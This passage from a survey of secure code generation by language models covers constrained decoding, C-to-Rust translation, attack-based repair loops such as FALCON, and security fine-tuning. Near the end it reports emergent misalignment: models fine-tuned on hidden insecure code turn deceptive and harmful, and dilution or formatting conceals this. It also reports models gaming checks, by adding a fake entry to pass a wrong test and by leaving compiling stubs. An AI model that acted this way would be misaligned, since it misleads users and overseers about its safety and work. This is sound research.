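A constraint can also enforce a rule with an exact definition. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, did this for the type rules of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler rejects, for instance, a number where a function expects text. An ordinary type checker won't work during generation because it would reject every unfinished program. The decoder instead has to determine whether the text so far could still become a valid program. If L is the set of valid programs, the acceptable beginnings are

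Lᵖ = { s : for some s′, the text s followed by s′ is in L }

The decoder samples a token and tests whether the extended text is still in Lᵖ. If it isn't, the decoder sets that token's probability to zero and samples again.

In one example, the variable `num` holds a number and CodeLlama 34B has just written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` expects text. Without constraints, the model adds a comma and a second argument, and the program doesn't compile. The constrained decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `num.toString()`, and allows the model to continue with `.toString()`. The model does so and completes the program correctly.

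On two sets of small programming tasks, using a type checker to constrain the model as it wrote reduced the number of programs that didn't compile by 74.8% and 56.0%. Preventing syntax errors alone would have reduced it by at most 9.0% and 4.8%. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average, and generation took 39% to 52% longer. Mündler and colleagues did not measure security, and there is little reason to expect a large effect, because a hostile file name and a harmless one have the same type.

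Even the gain in working code depends on how developers apply the constraint. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same decoder on the same six models and found that unconstrained generation passed more tests in almost every setting. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, solved 82% of one task set without the constraint and 72% with it. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Mündler and colleagues used the constraint only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it, whereas Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program.

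The decoder doesn't support all of TypeScript, so it rejects some valid programs. Its type checker rejected 982 of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model had written without constraints. One of them called a function, `isPalindrome`, that was defined further down, which TypeScript allows but the decoder doesn't. With the constraint on, the model wrote `is`, couldn't continue to `isPalindrome`, and completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that does something else. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers.

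Biagiola and colleagues then tried a simpler language, the configuration format TOML, for which they could write a complete set of syntax rules. Constraints now improved correctness, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the rules, correctness fell by as much as 97%. So a constraint that wrongly excludes valid programs can do more harm than no constraint, and even a complete one helps strong models least.

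### From local patterns to whole programs

*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding to some properties that depend on the values in a program. In its example, a C function requests memory and then stores 16 divided by `num` in it. The request might fail and return a null pointer, and `num` might be zero. Once the model has written the line that divides and stores, no later code can prevent either error. AGDecode treats the unwritten parts of the program as blanks, translates the program into logical constraints and has an automatic solver look for a way to fill the blanks that keeps the program safe. If there is none, AGDecode rejects the proposed token, so the model has to write the missing checks first.

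AGDecode can guarantee that a program has no null-pointer errors, division by zero or uninitialised variables, but only if the solver reaches an answer. When the solver does not, AGDecode can either reject the token or let the model continue and complete the check later. Rejecting the token may exclude good programs, and continuing gives no guarantee until the check succeeds.

Extending this to security in general is much harder, as the file server from the first section shows. Suppose the model has just joined the visitor's file name to the folder's location. The program so far is neither safe nor unsafe, because the next line might check the path. Fu and colleagues make the same point about code that has not yet cleaned up a user's input. A decoder that rejects the code at this point would rule out safe programs. If it waits until the call that opens the file, it has to establish whether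 the earlier code has made the path safe, which may require following the name through several functions and files and working out how the operating system treats links. This is the full verification problem, made harder because part of the program hasn't been written yet.

Some security flaws appear only when you compare different runs of a program. For example, a server's error messages can reveal which files exist because its replies to two requests differ, even though each reply may be harmless on its own. To prevent this, a decoder would need a rule that compares runs. Current constraints therefore work best for flaws that are visible in a short stretch of code or that follow from simple facts about its variables.

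### Safe languages and database interfaces

Choosing a safer programming language leaves the check to the compiler, which examines the finished program. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) point out that Rust's guarantee against using released memory holds in full only if the program and all its dependencies avoid the keyword `unsafe`. Under the same condition, the program can't access memory outside the data it is using, and its parallel threads can't interfere with each other's memory. Arvinte and Cornelius attribute up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors, so these guarantees cover a lot. They don't prevent crashes, however. A Rust program stops if it tries to read past the end of an array, and an attacker who can trigger this at will may be able to take a service offline.

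Memory safety also does not prevent many other kinds of flaws. SecureForge tested only Python, which is memory-safe, and found flaws in 23% of programs, so almost all of these were unrelated to memory safety, such as injection and missing authentication.

Libraries can prevent some of these vulnerabilities. For example, database libraries offer *parameterised queries* to prevent SQL injection. The program supplies a command containing placeholders and passes the user's values separately. The database determines the command's structure without using those values, so they can't change it.

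Placeholders protect each query that uses them properly, but the same library usually also accepts commands that the program has assembled from pieces of text. Models mostly write the safe form, and a project can guarantee it by allowing database access only through an interface that accepts fixed commands. Placeholders can stand only for values, not for table or column names. If visitors can choose which column a page sorts by, the program needs a separate safeguard, such as a list of permitted names.

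### Translating C to Rust

New code can start out in Rust, but a great deal of critical software is in C, which lacks Rust's protections. In July 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA (2024) announced the TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), arguing that advances in language models might make it possible to rewrite old code on a large scale. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translations should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. The participants include the chip maker Intel and four universities. The universities share a $5 million award, according to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025).

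IDEAS, an Intel tool that Arvinte and Cornelius work on, translates C programs into Rust. It uses conventional software to split the C program into functions and data structures, then sends them to a language model one at a time, or in small groups when they depend on each other. Every translated file begins with a line that makes the compiler reject `unsafe` code. If a piece doesn't compile, IDEAS has the model try again. Once it compiles, IDEAS connects it to the remaining C code and runs the project's tests on the combined program. The connecting code often has to use `unsafe`, so the full safety guarantee doesn't hold until no C remains.

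By August 2026, IDEAS had translated 75 of 80 test projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70 with GPT-5.4, counting only those that passed all their tests. The projects had 150 to 3,000 lines each, and some had only one test. Newer models have since replaced both.

Arvinte and Cornelius also had Claude Opus 4.6 translate a much larger C program, a command-line tool of about 112,000 lines built on the version-control library libgit2. They withheld its tests from the model. The translation cost about $2,500, compiled and contained no `unsafe` code, but several commands crashed as soon as they started. The model had left some file operations as empty stubs, which the compiler accepted. Fixing the faults they found took eight hours of human work and $6.50 of further model use, after which the tool completed the project's benchmark script. The compiler had checked memory safety, but they had to run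 the program to find out whether it still did what the C version did.

Other projects compare the old and new programs more systematically. Google's security team used AI to replace giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, with a Rust version. They compared the two using *differential fuzzing*, which runs both versions on many generated inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that such translations still need human oversight.

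Two AI-made Rust versions of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, also appeared in 2026. The makers of one say it cost $8,600. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl's development, lists reasons curl was a favourable case in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*: models have trained on its code for years, its documentation is extensive, and thousands of test cases are available to check a new version. He adds that writing the code once was never the hard part. Translating an old C program with few tests into safe Rust would still remove the memory errors, but its owners would have much less evidence that the translation had kept the original's other security checks.

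## Finding and repairing flaws before code is accepted

Prompts, decoding constraints and safe languages all take effect while the model writes. Once a program exists, a developer can also check it and have the model fix any problems found. This is usually done in a loop, where a checker reports problems to the model and the model revises the code. The loop ends when the checker finds no problems or the allowed number of rounds runs out. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes *internal* feedback, which the model produces itself, from *external* feedback, which comes from an independent tool.

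### Four kinds of security signal

A *security signal* is an automatic verdict on whether code is secure that guides repair or training. Most repair loops use one of four.

The oldest of these tools is the static analyser. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) describes an early loop that passed reports from Bandit, a Python analyser, back to the model. Each report named the line and the type of flaw but didn't suggest a fix. Having a model restate the report in plain language helped by only 1% to 2%, according to Kadam. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Blyth, Licorish and Treude used Bandit and a second analyser with GPT-4o, and the rate of security issues fell from over 40% to 13% within ten rounds. However, Kadam cites a finding that relying on analysers alone overestimates security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs they pass as secure don't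 work.

A language model can also review the source code. It can find flaws that no analyser rule covers, but it has to predict what the program will do without running it.

Model-written tests run the program. The model picks a hostile input and writes down the result that a secure program should give. If that expected result is wrong, the repair loop will push the coding model to break correct code.

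The remaining option is to attack the program without stating a correct result in advance, and then to judge what happened.

All four signals are open to *over-optimisation*, in which the score rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. Repair loops are prone to this because they stop as soon as the checker reports no flaw, even if the flaw remains in a form the checker can't detect.

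### How FALCON attacks and judges a program

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that runs attacks and keeps the attacker separate from the verifier that judges the results.

The attacker is a language model. It receives the public task description, the new code, and a target, which is one function, method or class that the code changed. For each target it writes five to ten *probes*, which are short scripts that set up a hostile situation, call the target and record the outcome. For the file server, a probe might put a marked file outside the public folder, request it from the server and record the reply. The attacker must not state an expected result or a verdict, and it can't see the benchmark's tests.

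FALCON runs each probe in an isolated environment and keeps a *trace*, a record of the input, the return value, any errors or security-relevant side effects, and the functions active at the time.

A badly written probe can produce false evidence, for example by replacing the function it is supposed to attack, or by opening the marked file itself and then reporting a leak. FALCON therefore applies nine rules to the probe's code before running it and three to the trace afterwards. The trace rules discard a probe unless the target ran and caused the recorded event. On tasks from real software projects, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, most of them after the run. If those probes had counted, the coding model might have spent rounds repairing code that was already secure.

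The verifier examines the remaining traces in three stages:

1. A crash check marks the program insecure if the target ended in a memory error.
2. A set of 21 rule-based detectors, covering 33 CWE numbers, searches the trace for signs of a particular kind of harm. The path traversal detector, for example, fires if the target read, wrote or returned a marked file from outside the permitted folder. Le and colleagues derived each detector from the catalogue's description of the flaw and did not tune any of them on benchmark results. If no detector fires, a simple filter clears traces that contain nothing suspicious.
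3. A language model judges any trace that is still undecided. It receives the trace and the task description, but not the program, and must answer "secure" or "insecure".

If any probe exposes a violation, the verdict is "insecure", and the coding model receives the probe, the trace and the reason. The verdict is "secure" if at least one probe passed the checks and none exposed a violation, and "no evidence" if every probe failed the checks. The repair loop stops after either of the last two verdicts because there is no flaw to report, but the developer should treat them differently, since a program with a "no evidence" verdict has not faced a valid attack.

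### The four signals compared

Le and colleagues tested all four signals on CWEval's 119 tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one solution per task and revised it over five rounds, guided by one of the signals. The researchers measured the true change with CWEval's own tests, which none of the signals used.

| Signal | Improvement according to the signal | Change in joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
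| FALCON | 33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| Static analyser (CodeQL) | 5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Model reading the source | 16.0 points | 0 |
| Model-written attack tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the joint pass rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, or from 73 tasks to 103. The first revision accounted for 24 of the 30 extra tasks.

With the source-reading model, six more Python programs passed by the last round, but four fewer passed in C++ and two fewer in Go, for a net change of zero. With the model-written tests, four more tasks passed in C and C++ and six fewer in the other languages. Both signals indicated steady progress while the code got no better overall, which is typical of over-optimisation.

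Le and colleagues ran each signal once, from its own set of first drafts, so the loss of 1.7 points (two tasks) could be chance. FALCON's lead of 22 tasks over CodeQL is too large to be chance. However, the benchmark suits FALCON, because CWEval's tests also run the code on hostile inputs and target flaws from the same catalogue as the detectors.

A separate experiment helps explain the result. Le and colleagues took attack inputs with known outcomes from CWEval and asked GPT-5.2 whether each program was secure. It was right 88% of the time when judging from the trace and 61% of the time when judging from the source. From the source, it called about half of the secure cases insecure. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a trace already shows the result of a well-chosen attack, while a model reading the source also has to think of the attack.

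The model judge mattered less than the rules. The crash check and the detectors were right 97.5% of the time without a language model, and adding the judge raised this to between 98% and 99%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the full verifier also cost about a fourteenth as much as having the same model read the source. The accuracy figures measure how reliably FALCON recognises a successful attack, but not how often its attacker finds one.

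Repair can make up for a weaker model on small tasks. On CWEval, FALCON raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model tested, from 52.9% to 77.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 70% without repair.

### Smaller gains in real projects

On SusVibes, where agents edit existing open-source projects, FALCON helped much less. Le and colleagues ran four models in three coding agents and averaged each model's results across the agents. The share of patches that met the benchmark's security standard rose from 20.3% to 25.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 24.9% for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two models gained 4.8 and 3.2 percentage points. The share of patches that worked also rose slightly.

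The tasks' reference solutions average 172 changed lines, compared with 10 in CWEval. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, points out that attack tests for whole applications require a lot of resources and depend on stored data and the framework in use. FALCON also aims each probe at a single piece of changed code, so it may miss flaws that arise from how parts of a project interact.

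### Agents that review, fuzz and test their own code

*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this type that uses GPT-4o in three roles. One agent writes Python code. A second, called the static analyser, is GPT-4o reading the source code. The third does *fuzzing*, which means running the program on many altered inputs and reporting any crashes. On 121 tasks, Bandit flagged 59 programs that GPT-4o wrote alone and 44 that AutoSafeCoder wrote. Crash reports led to only five fixes, probably because most security flaws in Python don't cause a crash. For example, a file server that sends out a private file keeps running normally. After four rounds of review, the static analyser still reported problems in 39 programs. On a separate set of tasks, the share of working programs fell from 90.9% to 87.8%.

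SCGAgent, which Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCGAgent*, designed, uses tests for a different purpose. Security comes from handwritten guidelines, such as checking that an array position is in bounds before using it. The model predicts which types of flaw are likely and applies the relevant guidelines one at a time. After each change, it runs functional tests that it wrote itself, to make sure that the stricter code still works. Saul and colleagues added these parts step by step, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CWEval's 31 tasks in C:

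| Version | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| No security guidance | 87.1% | 60.6% |
| Guidelines only | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| Guidelines, with code revised until it passes the tests | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Guidelines, with either code or tests revised | 85.2% | 75.5% |

Forcing the code to pass the tests made it worse, because many of the tests were wrong. Some called library functions incorrectly, and others checked for things the task didn't require. The final version of SCGAgent has the model judge whether the code or the test is wrong, and writes new tests if the model decides it is the test. The method still depends on the model's skill at writing tests. SCGAgent scored 7.8 points lower with GPT-4o, and 5.1 points lower with o4-mini, than a one-sentence reminder to write secure code.

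*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, a system that adds two safeguards. SecGent writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists and never changes them afterwards. It keeps a revision only if the code passes a test it previously failed and still passes every test it previously passed. Across five models, SecGent kept 291 revisions. Of these, 71 turned a program that wasn't both working and secure into one that was, and 11 did the reverse. In 66 of the 71 successes, the original program hadn't worked, so these revisions mostly repaired functionality.

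In one of the 11 failures, a wrong test led the model to break a correct program. The task was to list the contents of a folder, but the generated test also expected the folder's own name in the list. The original program correctly left the name out, so it failed the test. The model then added a made-up entry with the folder's name, and SecGent kept the change because both of its tests now passed.

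SecGent also reports recent results for a strong model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had a joint pass rate of 81.2% on CWEval with a plain prompt. The rate rose to 89.4% when SecGent added descriptions of the flaws most relevant to each task and instructions to preserve function, and repair raised it to 92.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the repair loop began. On small functions, a repair loop now has less to fix in code from strong models than FALCON had in code from GPT-5.4 mini.

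### Whether repeated revision adds flaws

Each revision can also introduce a new flaw. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure programs and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row. The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, while requests for better security led to 38, some of them from needless layers of encryption or validation. No checker was run and nobody reviewed the code between rounds, so the results apply more to unsupervised rewriting than to repair.

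Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a similar pattern with 24 small programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. For three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.2% to 10.5%, but this count included only severe flaws, so those models may not be safer.

Chen and colleagues then had Semgrep reject any revision that caused new alerts. The number of alerts never rose, but in 20.8% of sequences a reviewing model found more hidden weaknesses at the end than at the start, compared with 12.5% without the check. In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated input. Semgrep raised no alert because the database queries still used placeholders. The deletion removed a second safeguard but did not necessarily make the code vulnerable. The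 increase is weak evidence because the reviewer was a model reading source code, the method that did poorly in FALCON's comparison.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied a loop with a checker on a much larger scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services and revised them for up to five rounds using reports from a static checker. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, at least one security check that had passed later failed. Most of these cases were ambiguous, because the same check applied to several resources and still passed for some of them. In 3.3% of runs, at least one check went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource. The true rate of regressions probably lies between these two figures, since one storage area losing its encryption is a real regression even if another keeps it. Earlier studies missed these regressions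 because they reported the best result so far, which can never go down.

Revisions that respond to a concrete failure appear to be safer than open-ended ones. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of feedback on the same starting programs and judged the results with tests that the repair loop never used. With short, structured reports of failed tests, revision repaired 80 of 465 programs and broke none that had been both working and secure. With raw logs, it repaired 83 and broke three. A developer can reduce the risk further by rerunning all earlier tests after each change and restoring the previous version if any fail.

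### Why surviving an attack search is not a guarantee

FALCON accepts a program after failing to find an input that makes it fail, whereas the verifier in a classic synthesiser must first establish that no such input exists. Ten probes of the file server test only ten combinations of file name and disk state. Le and colleagues therefore define "secure" to mean only that no accepted probe exposed a violation within the budget.

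Their results depend heavily on that budget. With one probe per task, GPT-5.4 found an apparent violation in 20% of the programs it had written for CWEval, compared with 36% with five to ten probes and 40% with ten to twenty. The rate was still rising, so some programs that survive a short search would fail a longer one. When Le and colleagues told the attacker to look for the wrong type of flaw, its success rate at two to five probes fell from 27% to 17%.

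Fixed tests have the same limit. Liang and colleagues found that, depending on the method, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every test in the loop failed the hidden tests. In one setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the loop's tests in advance and all its programs passed them, but 18% failed the hidden tests. More rounds would not have helped, because the loop triggers a revision only when a program fails one of its own tests.

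Repair also makes surviving an attack weaker evidence that a program is secure. The loop keeps changing the code until none of the attacker's probes succeed, so it selects for programs that this particular attacker can't break. In FALCON's repair experiments, the attacker was the same model as the coder, and that model may overlook the same types of flaws when it attacks code as when it writes it.

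Finally, a violation has to be visible in a trace. For example, if a file server leaks information through differences between its error messages, a probe that makes a single request would record nothing wrong.

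## Fine-tuning on secure and insecure code

A repair loop fixes one program but doesn't change the model, so the next program may contain the same flaw. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that its first drafts become safer. But a model trained to avoid vulnerabilities is often worse at writing code that works, and good training data is scarce.

### Why models reproduce flaws

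A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting existing text, including a great deal of public code. For a program x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L(x) = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if the model gave it 10%. The formula doesn't measure whether the program is secure. If most public code that joins a file name to a folder omits the safety check, a model that predicts such code well will omit the check too.

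*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes a test of this with a path traversal flaw found in many GitHub projects. Popular chatbots of the time reproduced the flaw in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when the prompt asked for secure code.

Filtering flawed programs out of the training data would address the cause. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) compared a model trained on filtered code with one trained on unfiltered code, and concluded that clean data helps but isn't enough. A filter can remove only the flaws it detects, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive.

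Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training a model from scratch because it continues the training of an existing model on a small dataset. Developers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Fine-tuning can change how secure a model's code is even when the data is unrelated to security. According to *SoK*, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on text that wasn't code raised the rate of vulnerabilities in their programs, though the programs worked at least as often as before.

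### Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code

Most methods train on pairs, usually the same function before and after a programmer fixed a flaw, because a secure program alone doesn't show which of its lines make it secure. For the file server, the two versions might differ only in the lines that resolve the path and compare it with the allowed folder.

Public repositories record the code before and after each change, but it is hard to tell which changes are security fixes. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) found that an existing dataset listed one change as a path traversal fix because its description contained "path" and "fix", when it had only changed a folder's name. Other entries mixed a real fix with unrelated tidying, or used a function that exists in only one project. He and Vechev checked entries by hand and kept 803 pairs of insecure and fixed code in Python, C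 and C++, covering nine types of flaw. Training on these pairs gave better security and functional correctness than training on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, automated the search for security fixes. They started with 145 million changes on GitHub and narrowed them to 150,000 using keywords and size limits. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the projects involved. It confirmed 1,211 fixes by reporting a flaw before the change and none afterwards. Two types of flaw dominated, and rebalancing and cleaning left 465 samples. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, suggest that the yield is low because programmers correct most insecure code before they save it to a repository.

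Larger datasets exist, but many of their labels are wrong. *VulValidate* (2026) audited all 35,849 entries that three widely used datasets label as vulnerable. It rebuilt the old and new versions of each project and looked for an input that triggered the flaw only in the old one. It confirmed 15,890 distinct vulnerable functions. That count also excludes duplicates, so the difference between the two figures overstates the error rate.

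"Secure" labels are harder to check than "insecure" ones. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) notes that a change may fix only part of a flaw, and that an unchanged function may contain an undiscovered flaw. A "secure" label therefore usually means only that one known flaw is gone.

### Raising and lowering the probability of tokens

SVEN, a method by He and Vechev, was an early attempt to train for secure code. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains two *prefixes*, short sequences of numbers that the model processes as if they came before the prompt. Developers attach one prefix to steer the model towards secure code. The other steers it towards vulnerable code, and He and Vechev trained it to test how easily an attacker could make a model less secure.

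Most of a function is identical in both versions, so SVEN marks each token with mₜ = 1 if the fix changed it and mₜ = 0 otherwise. It then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_LM + w₁ L_CT + w₂ L_KL

L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss, restricted to the changed tokens. It trains each prefix to produce its own kind of code. L_CT contrasts the two prefixes:

L_CT = − Σₜ mₜ log [ P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | ¬c)) ]

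Here c is the prefix that matches the program and ¬c is the other one. Suppose the token that starts a safety check in a secure program has probability 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable one. The fraction is then 0.75, and training increases it by moving the two probabilities further apart. L_KL protects the model's ability to write working code. It applies only to unchanged tokens and penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without the prefix.

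With the secure prefix, the share of valid programs that passed CodeQL's security checks rose from 59.1% to 92.3% for CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2022. With the vulnerable prefix, it fell to 36.8%. The model's scores barely changed when He and Vechev tested whether its code worked, but they used a separate set of tasks for this. SVEN's gains are much smaller when the same program has to pass both kinds of test.

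SafeCoder, by He and colleagues, changes the model's own weights. It mixes security pairs into *instruction tuning*, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. Ordinary examples use the ordinary loss, which is meant to preserve the model's other skills. For the pairs, SafeCoder adds two losses, again restricted to the tokens that differ:

L_sec = − Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ), for the secure version

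L_vul = − Σₜ mₜ log(1 − P(xₜ)), for the vulnerable version

One pair of functions in the dataset creates an encryption key. The vulnerable version sets the key's length to 1,024 bits, which is too short, and the secure version sets it to 2,048. L_vul is 2.3 if the model gives the short length a probability of 90%, and 0.11 if the probability is 10%. Training therefore lowers the probability of 1,024 while leaving the rest of the function alone.

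For StarCoder-1B, the share of secure programs was 63% after ordinary instruction tuning and 92% with SafeCoder, while the share of ordinary programming tasks solved fell from 20.4% to 19.4%. Removing L_vul from SafeCoder lowered the share of secure programs to 87%, and removing the restriction to changed tokens lowered it to 80%. However, CodeQL was used both to select the new training pairs and to evaluate the results, and the loss of working code was far larger in Peng and colleagues' tests on CWEval.

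SafeCoder also did little to prevent types of flaw that its training data didn't cover. On these, the share of generated code that was secure rose by ten percentage points for Mistral 7B but changed little or fell for the three other models tested.

### Learning from a model's own mistakes

ProSec addresses the shortage of public pairs by having the model write both the flawed code and the repair. First, another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rewrites ordinary coding requests to make a particular type of flaw likely. The model being trained answers each request several times, and a static analyser flags the flawed answers. The model then receives its flawed code with a description of the problem and writes a repair. Xu and colleagues keep the repairs that pass the analyser. This works because a model can often fix a flaw it is told about, even one it wouldn't have avoided unprompted.

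ProSec then uses *preference tuning*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for one pair is

L = − log σ( (β/|y₁|) log P(y₁ | x) − (β/|y₂|) log P(y₂ | x) − γ )

Here x is the request, y₁ is the preferred answer (the repaired program) and y₂ is the rejected answer (the flawed one). Dividing by the lengths |y₁| and |y₂| makes long and short programs comparable. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale and γ sets the desired margin. The loss falls as the repaired program becomes more likely relative to the flawed one, which can happen even while both programs become less likely.

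Training on these pairs alone can make a model overcautious. If a function that cleans up text appears only in the preferred answers, the model may start calling it everywhere, even in programs where it garbles the output. Xu and colleagues therefore add pairs for ordinary requests in which the ordinary answer is preferred and the security-hardened one rejected. When they used 10% of these extra pairs, the analyser flagged 6% of the model's programs, but the model solved only 15% of ordinary tasks. With 70% of the pairs, those figures rose to 26% and 45%.

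With the full method, the share of flagged programs fell from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama 7B. Both models also did slightly better on ordinary tasks. With SafeCoder's data used in the same way, the shares fell only to 45% and 40%. As with SafeCoder, over-optimisation may account for part of the gain, because the results were also scored using static analysis.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, offer evidence on why it helps to train on the contrast between the two versions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the secure halves of SVEN's pairs and another on the vulnerable halves, then compared how the weights had changed. With ordinary fine-tuning, the two sets of changes pointed in broadly similar directions for all six models, with cosine similarities from 0.33 to 0.77 (1 means identical directions,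 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). Both copies had apparently learned mostly to write the kind of code in the dataset, secure or not. With a preference method that concentrates on the tokens that differ between the two versions, the similarity ranged from −0.73 to 0.03.

Their own method, SecVecCoder, uses this second kind of training and combines the results:

W = W_base + (W_sec − W_base) − θ (W_vul − W_base)

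The method adds the change learned from secure code to the original weights and subtracts θ times the change learned from vulnerable code. This raised the joint pass rate on CodeGuard+ by 2.1 to 36.0 points, depending on the model. The main test had only 17 tasks, so each task accounts for almost six points.

Specialised losses don't always beat simple training. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), ordinary LoRA fine-tuning produced safe code 67.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for SVEN trained on the same data. The training and test examples came from the same source, which favours any method that imitates the data closely. The score also didn't measure whether the code worked.

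### Security cues in several layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the final one predicts the next token. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, argue that earlier methods draw their training signal almost entirely from that final layer, where information about security may have faded. They tested this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise vulnerable code from each layer's activity. In four of five models, the probe's confidence peaked before the final layer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, for example, it was 0.89 at layer 9 of 36 and 0.33 at the final layer. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter version, where it peaked at the final layer.

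DeepGuard combines the top four layers and passes the result to a small network, the *analyser*, which gives each program a security score s between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = L_gen + w₁ max(0, Δ − (s_sec − s_vul)) + w₂ L_KL

The middle term penalises the model and analyser until the secure program outscores the vulnerable one by a margin of Δ. L_gen is the ordinary prediction loss on secure programs, and L_KL keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

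As the model writes, DeepGuard also raises the probability of tokens that were typical of secure training programs and lowers the probability of those typical of vulnerable ones. The analyser reads the prompt once and sets the strength of this adjustment for the whole program.

The probes only partly support this design. In three of the five models, probe confidence peaked less than a third of the way up the network, well below the four layers DeepGuard uses. Even so, using four layers instead of one raised Seed-Coder-8B's joint pass rate from 73.8% to 80.7%.

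Across the five models, the joint pass rate averaged 63.8% without modification, 67.0% with SVEN and 74.8% with DeepGuard. DeepGuard's average relative gain over SVEN was 11.9%. On both DeepSeek-Coder models, Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding outperformed DeepGuard by five to eight percentage points, with the help of handwritten constraints. The test had fewer than 20 tasks.

Most of DeepGuard's benefit may come from the adjustment during writing rather than from fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues switched the adjustment off for Seed-Coder-8B, the joint pass rate fell to 61.5%, just below the unmodified model's 61.8%. But the adjustment also makes the model worse at ordinary programming. On a standard set of tasks, Seed-Coder-8B solved 77.4% before any changes, 79.6% after fine-tuning alone and 72.1% with the adjustment on. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B fell from 34.8% to 24.5%. Developers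 can turn the adjustment off for tasks where security doesn't matter, but they would have to identify those tasks first.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on vulnerable code can change its behavior well beyond coding. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant gave insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected for their striking answers, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

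Models in two control experiments didn't become misaligned. One set was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that hidden flaws imply bad intent, while code supplied on request does not. Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

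The result of the second control now looks less certain. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, and the model again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version of the questions.

Diluting the insecure code also hid the problem. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation seemed normal on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as Python text. With this formatting, some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

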